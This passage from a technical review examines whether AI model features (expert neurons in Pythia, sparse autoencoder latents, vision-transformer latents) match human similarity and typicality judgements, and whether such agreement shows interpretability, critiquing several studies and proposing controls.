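| Domain | Real group | Random concepts | Random domain |
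|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 75.8 | 9.2 | 12.7 |
| Vehicle | 73.6 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Furniture | 70.0 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Vegetable | 69.3 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Subject | 65.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Organ | 58.0 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Colour | 54.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Clothes | 43.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Animal | 42.5 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Occupation | 32.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

Every domain is far above both baselines. Occupation has the lowest figure, as it does in the two smaller models, where it is around 15%. Its members are doctor, teacher, driver and musician, who do quite different things. The smallest model has some very high results, including 100% for both animal and vehicle, but these may rest on very few neurons, since its figures for sport and occupation, 85.71% and 14.29%, equal six sevenths and one seventh to two decimal places.

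The baselines rule out chance, but they don't show that the model represents "animal" as a broader category than "dog". Both replace the right group with a wrong one, without testing a fifth animal, such as cow, in place of "animal". If 42% of the neurons shared by cat, dog, cheetah and horse were also experts for cow, the result for "animal" would only show that "animal" is related to the other four concepts.

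This is a serious possibility because, when Fedzechkina and colleagues compared concepts two at a time, the broad concept overlapped less with its members than the members did with one another. For example, motorcycle shared more experts with bicycle than with vehicle. A fifth member might therefore do better on the hierarchy test than the broad concept. A more direct sign of a hierarchy would be that most experts for "animal" are also experts for each kind of animal, while each kind has many experts that "animal" lacks.

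### Could the overlap come from the sentences?

The expert sets depend on the text as well as the network. Sentences about cats and sentences about dogs are likely to contain "pet", "fur" and "owner". A neuron that only detected the word "pet" could qualify as an expert for both concepts, and the overlap would reflect the vocabulary Mistral used.

Such a neuron can pass the threshold that gave the best correlations even if the word isn't very common. Suppose "pet" appears in 30% of the cat sentences and 1% of the others, and the neuron responds randomly to sentences without it. Ranking the sentences by its response puts 120 cat sentences and 10 others at the top, with the rest in random order below. The neuron's average precision is then about 0.55, which is above the threshold.

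The researchers' prompts made shared vocabulary more likely because they included WordNet definitions, and definitions of similar things use similar words. The definition of poppy begins "annual or biennial or perennial herbs", and one of Mistral's sample sentences describes poppies as "herbaceous plants that can grow annually, biennially, or perennially". Definitions of other garden flowers would probably lead to much the same sentence. Mistral also had the least varied vocabulary of the three chat models, with a ratio of different words to total words of 0.18, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4.

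The test may also reflect similarities in the generated text rather than what the Pythia models learned about the concepts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is more capable than any of the Pythia models, generated the sentences about cats and dogs. If it generated similar sentences for similar concepts, even a network that had learned little about either concept could show overlapping responses. This might be why a model with only 70 million parameters reached 0.70.

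The result after a single training step is some evidence against the simplest form of this objection. The sentences were the same at every stage, so if shared words were enough to produce the correlation in any network, it should have appeared in the nearly untrained one too. But a network must learn to respond to particular words before its neurons can detect them, and it could do this early in training without learning much about cats. The early result therefore doesn't show whether the later correlation needs anything beyond word detectors.

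A control that leaves out the network would answer this more directly. One can run the same procedure with words in place of neurons:

1. Remove the names of the concepts from the sentences.
2. Treat every remaining word as a detector that responds to a sentence if the sentence contains it, and compute its average precision for each concept.
3. Keep the words that score above a threshold, and compute the Jaccard similarity between the word sets of two concepts.
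4. Correlate these similarities with the scores for the 1,000 MEN pairs.

Most single words are weaker detectors than a good neuron, so the threshold would need to be lower. One could choose it using the other 2,000 pairs. A simpler version would count the words in each concept's sentences and compare concepts by the cosine similarity of their counts.

A partial correlation can measure what the neurons add to the words. The neuron overlap correlates with MEN at 0.79; the other figures here are invented. Suppose the word sets correlated at 0.75 with MEN and at 0.85 with the neuron overlap. The neurons' partial correlation with MEN, controlling for the words, would be 0.44. If the word sets correlated at only 0.50 with MEN and 0.60 with the neuron overlap, it would be 0.71. Another control is to shuffle the words within each sentence before the network processes them. If the neuron overlap's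 correlation with MEN stayed the same, it could not depend on anything the network learns from word order.

Fedzechkina and colleagues report neither control in the preprint. If the sentence-embedding comparison in their later versions used the same sentences, it addresses part of the problem, because both methods would have had the same vocabulary. It still wouldn't show how well similarity based on vocabulary alone matches human judgements.

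A high score for the word control would show that correlation with MEN can't distinguish neurons that detect concepts from neurons that only detect words. It would not prove that the expert neurons only detect words, because the words that appear near a word are good evidence of its meaning, and a network with excellent neurons for animals would also respond to sentences about pets and fur. Determining which kind of neuron they are would require other evidence.

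### The evidence from steering

The best reply to the vocabulary objection is that changing expert neurons changes what a model writes. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that Xavier Suau, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, who developed the search method, steered a model using a concept's expert neurons. That result doesn't depend on how well the overlap between expert sets matches human ratings, and neurons with no effect on the model's output couldn't have produced it.

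*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), a related Apple study, scored neurons by how well they separate toxic sentences from others, and turned each one down in proportion to its score. This made models up to 2.2 times less toxic and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 0.72. The neuron score was the area under the ROC curve, a different measure of a detector's quality, on which random guessing does score 0.5.

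These results support the search method more than the similarity scores. Toxicity is a matter of style as much as subject, and lowering it doesn't show whether the experts for cat and dog overlap to the right degree. A detector for "pet" might also be useful for steering, since raising its activity could well produce more text about cats.

*Redefining Experts*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found in experiments on two datasets of toxic comments that signals from whole layers were more robust than those from single neurons. It also criticises earlier steering work for assuming that the neurons that detect toxic text are the ones that generate it. The same distinction applies to expert neurons for a concept such as cats, because the expert search measures how a neuron responds to text the model is given. A separate experiment is needed to show what the neuron contributes when the model writes.

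The preprint contains no steering experiments on the Pythia experts. Fedzechkina and colleagues considered activating the neurons that "animal" and "dog" share and examining the resulting text, but decided against it. They would have had to choose how many experts to activate, and both the earlier work and their own preliminary trials had shown that this number affects text quality and how strongly the concept comes through. They also had no clear expectation of what the shared neurons should produce.

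That number also matters for the similarity result, because the match with people was best when the expert sets included everything above the loosest threshold, and the neurons that steer a model well might be a much smaller group at the top. To connect the two findings, one could suppress only the experts that cat and dog share and check whether the model then treats cats and dogs as less alike when it answers questions about them. Suppressing the same number of other cat experts would show whether the shared ones matter more.

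## Sparse autoencoder features under the same test

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to compare concepts using neurons. Many interpretability researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the hidden states of an already trained language model. The SAE converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The positions in this list are called latents. Some latents respond to recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the few latents that are active for "cat" might show what the model represents about cats.

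### From a hidden state to a short list

For a hidden state x, the SAE's encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

The encoder first subtracts a constant vector b from the state, much as centring subtracts an average. It then computes one number per latent by taking the dot product of that latent's row of W with the shifted state and adding the latent's entry in c. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If the numbers for four latents are 2.1, −0.4, 0.7 and −1.3, the final values are 2.1, 0, 0.7 and 0, so only the first and third latents are active.

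A decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state by adding up one fixed direction d for each active latent:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to keep the following sum small:

(squared error of the rebuilt state) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The second term penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. In Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, a hidden state has 640 entries. The available SAEs turn it into about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. The sparsest SAEs were trained with a target of 10 to 20 active latents per token, and the least sparse with a target of 60 to 150.

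If each latent stood for one concept, the lists of active latents for robin and penguin might share those for birds and animals and differ in those for flying and cold places. Counting shared latents would then roughly count what the two birds have in common. Cosine similarity is less direct because a few very large entries unrelated to meaning can determine it. Overlap weights every active latent equally, and one can look up which latents produced a score.

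Earlier evidence suggests that sparse representations can preserve similarity. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) compared sparse word vectors with the dense vectors they came from and found that the two did about equally well on MEN, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. However, those vectors represented whole words and did not come from inside a language model.

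*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAE latents follow a word's meaning. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. The most active latent should be the same if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different otherwise. SAEs with a plain ReLU activation did best. JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, came second, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, came last. Researchers had introduced JumpReLU and TopK because they reconstruct hidden states more accurately for a given number of active latents, so SAEs that reconstruct more accurately do not necessarily separate meanings better.

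### Categories and their typical members

The human data for the main SAE test come from *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), for which Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitised three classic psychology studies of categories, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together the studies contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and fruit.

Participants in the original studies judged typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. For example, a robin is a much more typical bird than a penguin. These ratings differ from those in SimLex-999 because people compared an item with the name of its category instead of comparing two arbitrary words. The distinctions are also fine, and the list has no unrelated pairs, such as robin and furniture, to raise the correlation.

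The data allow two tests. For typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between the vectors for an item and its category name, such as robin and bird, and then the Spearman correlation between these cosines and the human ratings. For category boundaries, they clustered the items using only the model's vectors, with as many groups as there are human categories, and checked how well the groups matched the human categories.

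The score for the second test is adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing an item's group reveals about its category. Even random groups reveal a little by luck, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance, E:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which later used the same data, takes H to be the larger of the two groupings' entropies. A grouping's entropy is the information needed to identify an item's group. Mutual information equals H only when the two groupings are identical, so a perfect match scores 1, while chance-level agreement scores about 0.

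Suppose the program sorts six words, three for birds and three for furniture, and puts "penguin" with the furniture. Then I is 0.46 bits, E is 0.18 and H is 1, so the AMI is 0.28/0.82, or 0.34. One mistake matters a lot in a list this short, but the example shows that the AMI can be middling even when most words are grouped sensibly.

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. None of them is current, and they could not test closed models because the method needs access to internal vectors. To get hidden states, they put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and averaged over the word's tokens.

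On category boundaries, every model did better than chance. The best layer had an average AMI of about 0.55, and BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. For input embeddings, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but no model listed in the paper's appendix exceeds 0.29 on any of the three datasets, and most are below 0.1. Bolik and colleagues got between 0.06 and 0.12 for the models they tried, so the lower figures are probably right.

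The typicality correlations were much weaker. The table shows them for the two larger datasets, first for input embeddings and then for the layer with the highest AMI. Word2vec and GloVe have no layers to choose from.

| Model | Rosch 1975, input | Rosch 1975, best AMI layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, input | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best AMI layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
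| GloVe | 0.33 | – | 0.35 | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that models' category boundaries are much like people's, but that models miss the structure inside the categories. They also suggest a trade-off, because the layers that separate categories best tend to do worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

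The evidence that models miss this inner structure is weaker than the evidence on boundaries, because the method could hide some of the typicality that the models do capture. The paper doesn't mention centring the vectors, and raw cosines between hidden states can be misleading. The significance marks are also consistent with a single correlation over all of a dataset's items. In that case, if "bird" has higher cosines with everything than "furniture" does, every bird counts as more typical than every chair, which adds noise to the ranking. Word2vec also did better than a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests a problem with the method, since the larger model surely has at least as much information about robins.

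The choice of human baseline makes little difference here, although it matters a lot for MEN and SimLex-999. Even if the typicality ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, a perfect model could still reach a correlation of 0.71.

Shani and colleagues' main claim is that models compress concepts more than people do. They score a grouping by adding the information needed to specify the groups to the spread of the vectors within each group, and the models' groups score better than the human categories. But they measure the spread in the model's own vectors, and the clustering program forms its groups to keep that spread small, so the human categories were almost certain to score worse.

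### Overlap of latents on the same words

Bolik and colleagues tested whether SAE latents match the human data more closely than hidden states do. They used the same sentence, "This is a {word}.", and ran the SAE on the hidden state at each of the word's tokens. They then represented each word by the set of latents active on at least one of its tokens. If "penguin" had two tokens with active latents {2, 5, 9} and {5, 9, 14}, its set would be {2, 5, 9, 14}. The similarity of two words is the Jaccard similarity of their sets.

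For the boundary test, they turned each similarity s into a distance of 1 − s and clustered the words with K-medoids, which needs only distances and so works for both Jaccard scores and cosines. The table gives the AMI at each model's best layer. They used six SAEs for each Gemma model, two each for GPT-2 and Llama, and one for Mistral.

| Model | Hidden states, cosine | Best SAE, Jaccard | Weakest SAE, Jaccard |
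|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Only 4 of the 35 SAEs beat the hidden states, all for the three largest Gemma models. Picking the best of six SAEs also favours the SAE column, and the differences there are small.

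SAEs with more active latents seem to do better. All four winners were of the least sparse kind. Across the five Gemma models, the least sparse SAEs have an average AMI of 0.45, the same as the hidden states, while the sparsest average 0.38. With only 10 to 20 active latents per token, two birds may have too little chance of sharing one.

Bolik and colleagues also ran the lowest-layer SAE on input embeddings. The overlap scores were lower than those from cosines for every model, and nearly all were below 0.06. This test is probably unfair, since these SAEs learned from hidden states that at least one layer had already processed.

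SAE overlap did no better than hidden states on typicality. Bolik and colleagues computed a separate Spearman correlation for each category, which avoids mixing birds with furniture. The correlations scattered around zero for all models, depths and SAE types. Crime was the main exception, with unusually strong correlations that were negative for some models and positive for others.

Correlations scattered around zero could still reflect a weak relationship. In a category of 30 items, a Spearman correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so if the true correlation were 0.1 everywhere, roughly three categories in ten would still come out negative. The result is therefore consistent with the weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found for most large models, but it rules out a clear improvement on them.

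SAE overlap agreed much better with the model's own cosine similarities. At each layer, the two measures ranked the members of a category similarly, though far from identically. This is unsurprising, because the SAE's only input is the hidden state. It can change how much each part of the state counts towards similarity, but it can't add information about penguins that the state lacks.

The set measure penalises longer words, because taking the union over tokens gives them larger sets, and larger sets lower the Jaccard score. Suppose "bird" has 100 active latents. A one-token word with 100 latents that shares 50 of them scores 50/150, or 0.33. A three-token word with 250 latents shares more with "bird", 60, but scores only 60/290, or 0.21. Averaging hidden states over tokens doesn't have this effect. Comparing only one-token words would show how much this affects the results.

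The main text uses only Gemma 3 270M with one SAE of the least sparse kind, with about 16,000 latents. A model that small might represent typicality poorly for reasons unrelated to SAEs. The experiments in the appendices largely remove this concern, since models up to 100 times larger gave much the same results.

### Shovel and yellow shovel

To find out why overlap didn't help, Bolik and colleagues tested whether latents are additive. If latents stand for concepts, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

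They first checked that an SAE can behave this way. They trained SAEs on artificial hidden states, made by adding together known directions that each stood for one feature. When a hidden state contained two features, the active latents mostly matched the union of the latents active for each feature alone, with Jaccard scores usually between 0.8 and 1.

For the real test, they built 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. They compared the latents at the noun's own tokens with and without the adjectives. The lost-latent rate is

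(latents active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (latents active for "shovel").

In an invented example, five latents are active for "shovel" and six for "yellow shovel".

| Latent | Activation for "shovel" | Activation for "yellow shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 21 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 72 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.6 |

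Latents 21 and 55 disappear, so the lost-latent rate is 2/5, or 40%. The two sets share three of their eight distinct latents, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/8, or 0.38. If the new phrase had kept all five latents and added the same three, the similarity would have been 5/8, or 0.63.

The actual loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It was smaller in early layers and, with a single adjective, levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. Five adjectives raised it by about another 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually caused the largest change. Bolik and colleagues conclude that, outside idealised settings, SAE latents don't combine like items in a bag, where adding one leaves the others in place.

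This could help explain the typicality result. If adding a harmless adjective can replace up to half of a noun's latents, the overlap between the latents for "robin" and "bird" probably also depends on many things other than what robins and birds have in common.

However, part of the loss may come from a change in grammar rather than in the concept. The noun follows an article in "This is a shovel" but an adjective in "This is a yellow shovel". Some latents may respond to that difference, which would fit the finding that the first adjective matters most. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is the shovel" would give a baseline for wording changes that don't affect the object. For the human side of the comparison, Bolik and colleagues assumed, quite reasonably, that an adjective changes a concept very little, but they didn't test this by asking people.

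Jaccard similarity and the lost-latent rate both ignore how strongly a latent is active. In the example, the two lost latents are 40% of the list but only 3% of the total activation for "shovel", 0.7 out of 22.7. A measure that weights latents by activation would count this as a minor change. Bolik and colleagues looked at the values before the final threshold. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. But these values were measured with the adjective present, so they don't show whether the latents were already weak without it.

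They examined several other explanations for the loss:

- The information may have been used earlier. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in a previous layer, mostly on the noun itself. That leaves many that had not.
- A specific latent may take over from a general one, a problem known as feature absorption. The Gemma SAEs have a training method designed to reduce it, yet their losses followed much the same pattern as those of the other SAEs.
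- New latents may interfere with old ones, because their directions are not exactly at right angles. Adding random latent directions to the hidden state did switch off other latents, but the losses didn't grow with depth as they had with real adjectives.

SAEs with a fixed number of active latents can't pass the adjective test. If an SAE always keeps 32 latents and "yellow" brings in 8 new ones at a one-token noun, 8 old ones must drop out, a loss of 25% whatever the latents mean. Bolik and colleagues point this out. It applies to the GPT-2 SAEs, which are TopK. It is less clear whether it applies to the Llama SAEs, because the paper's text calls them TopK-style while its table lists them as JumpReLU. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Mistral one uses plain ReLU, so their losses can't come from a fixed limit.

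Every SAE faces a weaker version of the same pressure, since training favors few active latents per input. But the SAEs trained on artificial states had a similar penalty and still kept most of their latents, so sparsity alone doesn't force an SAE to lose many latents.

Plain ReLU SAEs separated word meanings best in Minegishi and colleagues' test, but they were tried only once here, on a Mistral model with SAEs for just a few layers. Their AMI was 0.29, close to the hidden states' 0.31. Almost all of their lost latents that had been active earlier were clearly negative at the noun rather than near zero, so the mechanism may differ between types of SAE.

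None of this work compares SAE overlap with word-pair ratings such as those in MEN, so it can't show whether SAE latents match human judgements better or worse than the expert neurons that Fedzechkina and colleagues studied. The amount of text also differs. Expert neurons are chosen by their responses to 1,400 sentences, whereas Bolik and colleagues' sets come from one four-word sentence, where a latent may be active because of the wording rather than the concept. Running the expert search on latents, with the same sentences, threshold and word pairs, would show whether the choice of unit or the amount of text makes the difference.

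## Whether agreement with people shows that a feature is interpretable

A correlation with human ratings describes a whole list of concept pairs, but researchers often use it to support a claim about individual features. The subtitle of *ExpertLens*, for example, calls the features that Fedzechkina and colleagues studied "highly interpretable", and much of the evidence in its abstract is agreement with people. The reasoning has three steps:

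1. The model's similarity scores put concept pairs in much the same order as people's ratings do.
2. So the model organises concepts as people do.
3. So people can understand the model's individual features.

Before taking a correlation with human judgements as evidence that a feature is interpretable, researchers need to rule out other causes, such as relatedness, concreteness or shared vocabulary in the test sentences. Even then, similar behaviour can come from different processing. The Max Planck Society's article *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way humans do?* quotes a researcher who found that vision networks often use fundamentally different strategies from people even when they seem to recognise objects in the same way.

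The third step follows from the second only if the human-like organisation is visible in single neurons or latents, not only in the network as a whole. The organisation may not be visible there even if the network matches people's similarity judgements perfectly.

### A perfect match with meaningless neurons

Suppose the cosines between a model's vectors matched human ratings exactly. Now rotate all the vectors together. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so for any two vectors x and y,

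(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y.

Setting y = x shows that the vectors' lengths don't change either. The cosine depends only on dot products and lengths, so every cosine stays the same and the match with human judgements is still perfect. But each neuron in the rotated model is a mixture of the original neurons.

In this invented example, the original model has one neuron for animals and one for things found indoors. The first rotated neuron is 0.6 times the animal neuron minus 0.8 times the indoor neuron, and the second is 0.8 times the animal neuron plus 0.6 times the indoor neuron.

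| Concept | Animal neuron | Indoor neuron | Rotated neuron 1 | Rotated neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| horse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| chair | 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 |

In both the original and rotated versions, cat has a cosine of 0.71 with horse and with chair, and horse and chair have a cosine of 0. A correlation computed from cosines is therefore the same for both models, even though anyone could label the original neurons and the rotated ones have no obvious meaning.

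Most of the usual corrections don't help us tell whether a feature is interpretable. Centring, whitening and removing the strongest directions all give the same cosines whether or not the vectors are rotated first. Standardising rescales each entry separately, so rotation does change the cosines, but that change doesn't show whether the entries mean anything.

The proof also doesn't show that the rotated model can't be understood. Adding 0.6 times its first neuron to 0.8 times its second recovers the animal neuron exactly. But someone has to find that combination, and the cosines contain no information about it.

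A rotation can change the overlap between sets of active neurons or latents, because it changes which ones are active. If a neuron counts as active when its value is above 2, cat and chair share one of two active neurons in the original model, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and horse and chair share none. After the rotation, cat and chair have identical sets, and horse and chair share one of two. So the formal objection doesn't apply to overlap scores, which depend on the individual neurons.

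Even so, neurons don't have to be meaningful for their overlap to match people's ratings. Imagine a very large number of neurons, each of which takes a random mixture of the vector's entries and is active if the result is positive. If two vectors are at an angle θ (in radians), a random neuron is active for exactly one of them with probability θ/π. It is active for both with probability (π − θ)/2π, and for at least one with probability (π + θ)/2π. The expected overlap is therefore close to

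(π − θ) / (π + θ).

The overlap between these random mixtures falls steadily as the angle grows, so it ranks the pairs exactly as the cosine does. If the cosines match human similarity judgements well, the overlaps will too.

The expert search uses a stricter test than whether a value is positive, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the same problem could arise. A simple control is to rotate a layer's activations at random, repeat the search for experts, and correlate the new overlaps with the ratings. If the correlation hardly drops, the original correlation isn't evidence about the original neurons in particular.

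A correlation based on overlap is also weak evidence about any single member of a set. Suppose each concept's set contains 100 meaningful neurons and 100 picked at random from 10,000. The random neurons add only about three shared neurons to each pair of concepts, so the pairs' ranking by overlap would stay nearly the same even though half of every set is meaningless.

### Six vision networks

Colin, Oliver and Serre tested whether models with human-like similarity have features that people find easier to understand. Their 2026 extended abstract, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, compares six vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose foundation models. DINOv2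 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network. For each of 559 varied images, they tested the three latents that mattered most to the network's classification. The 228 participants, about 40 per network, saw images that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps showing where it responded in those images, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new image.

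The score for a click depends on how strongly the latent responded at that point. Let p be the share of the image with a weaker response than the clicked point, and m the share with a response below the image's average. The score is

0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If 70% of an image is below average, a click on a point that ranks above 85% of the image scores 0.75, and a click on one that ranks above 35% scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 counts as chance, although random clicks on this image would average 0.40.

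*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) is a full paper on the same experiment. The table gives each network's localisation score and its agreement with two sets of human similarity judgements, all as percentages. The fine-grained set tests small visual differences, and the coarse set consists of the THINGS odd-one-out choices.

| Network | Localisation score | Fine-grained agreement | Coarse agreement |
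|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

The localisation score correlated strongly with coarse agreement (r = 0.84, p = 0.04) but not significantly with fine-grained agreement (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand if a network groups things into the same broad categories as people do.

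Coarse agreement may predict the localisation score better than fine-grained agreement does, but six networks are too few to establish this. Having 228 participants makes each network's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of networks. The usual 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from 0.09 to 0.98, and the one for −0.41 runs from −0.92 to 0.60. Williams' test gives t = 1.9 for the difference between the two correlations, and with six networks t would have to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

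The result also depends on the kind of correlation. The full paper labels both figures as Spearman correlations, but they match the numbers in the table only as Pearson correlations. The Spearman correlation with coarse agreement is 0.77, and ordering six networks at random would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 10% of the time.

Much of the correlation comes from DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are low on both measures. Among the other four models, the Pearson correlation is 0.51. The fine-grained scores span only about four percentage points, so range restriction could hide a real relationship there. On a second dataset of coarse judgements, Colin and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of 0.71 (p = 0.11).

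A different property, locality, was more strongly linked to the localisation score (0.91). Locality is how much a latent's response is confined to a small part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2, although their coarse agreement was nearly the same. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate properties that vary together.

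The full paper adds an experiment in which people described each latent in their own words, bringing the total to 377 participants. Coarse agreement correlated at 0.85 with how well the descriptions fitted the images and with how well different people's descriptions agreed. These correlations come from the same six networks, so they don't add much independent support.

People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, even though that network had the lowest localisation score and the least agreement between descriptions. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

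### Comparing neurons by their example images

Researchers can also ask people how similar two neurons seem. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* to check a computed similarity score. Their method collects the image patches that most activate a neuron, passes them through a separate model such as CLIP, and averages the resulting vectors. The score for two neurons is the cosine similarity of their average vectors.

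In each task of the human study, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three sets of ten image patches. Two sets came from the same neuron and the third from another, randomly chosen neuron. Participants picked the odd set out, then rated their confidence and how similar the odd set was to the others. The study had six versions, each with 50 tasks.

Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between their computed measures and people's judgements. Participants found the odd set 85.6% of the time, compared with over 97% when it was chosen using the computed similarities.

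The paper reports that over 218 people took part. Three separate studies kept 59, 74 and 85 results after exclusions, a total of 218 out of 306. The similarity study is the smallest and lost the most results, keeping 59 of 108, or about ten for each version.

That study excluded anyone who found the odd set less than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. It also excluded anyone whose confidence and similarity ratings had a correlation above 0.15, because people should be less confident when the sets look more alike.

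Both rules probably raise the reported agreement. The accuracy rule removes careless workers, whose ratings would mostly add noise, but it may also remove careful people who couldn't tell the neurons apart. Their failure is evidence that the neurons are hard to understand. The rule also raises the participants' average accuracy directly.

The confidence rule selects people by the same similarity ratings that the study then correlates with the computed scores. It is a weak filter against random answers, since with 50 tasks only about 15% of people who rated at random would exceed 0.15. It mainly excludes people who used one of the scales the wrong way round. Neither rule uses the computed scores, so Dreyer and colleagues didn't choose people for agreeing with their method. But with 45% of the results excluded, it would be useful to report the correlation for all 108 as well.

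The study also has limited relevance to interpretability because the network being examined only determines which patches belong to each neuron, and the separate model computes the similarity. A high correlation therefore shows that CLIP or a similar model compares sets of pictures much as people do. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated things gets an average vector, and people can still judge how similar its pictures look to another neuron's.

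Dreyer and colleagues' clarity measure is better for this purpose. It is the average cosine similarity between a neuron's example images, so a neuron whose examples have little in common scores low. In one of the other two studies, people judged how easy it was to see a common theme in a neuron's examples, and their judgements also correlated well with clarity. Clarity is evidence about a single neuron rather than about the relations between neurons. However, it is computed only from the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, so it doesn't measure the neuron's weaker responses.

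*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) takes a similar shortcut, using computed image similarity to estimate how predictable people will find a neuron. The estimates matched people's results moderately well in the early layers of an old vision network, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

### Predicting a feature's response

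A more direct way to show that people understand a feature is to have them predict when it will respond to new inputs. Colin and colleagues' click task does this for images. For text, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) calls a latent interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if they can't describe the difference.

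In their test, a person sees five short pieces of text. Four activate the latent and one, the intruder, does not. Highlighting marks the tokens that activated the latent in the four texts, and random tokens in the intruder. The person has to find the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time.

Across 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, people found it 64% of the time on average. They found it 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. People succeeded more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the task themselves, so other people might do worse.

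Unlike a correlation based on cosines, this test scores each latent separately, and rotating the latents into mixtures would probably lower the scores. But the test doesn't check whether a label is right. The supposed coffee features that responded to "cappuccino" only at the fragment "app" could score very well even though "coffee" is the wrong label, because a person would see "app" highlighted four times and spot the intruder immediately.

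The design of a prediction test can also change which network seems more interpretable. In earlier studies, people saw images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this with uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the image that looked like the weak examples. ResNet-50 had originally seemed more interpretable, at 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

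### Changing the feature

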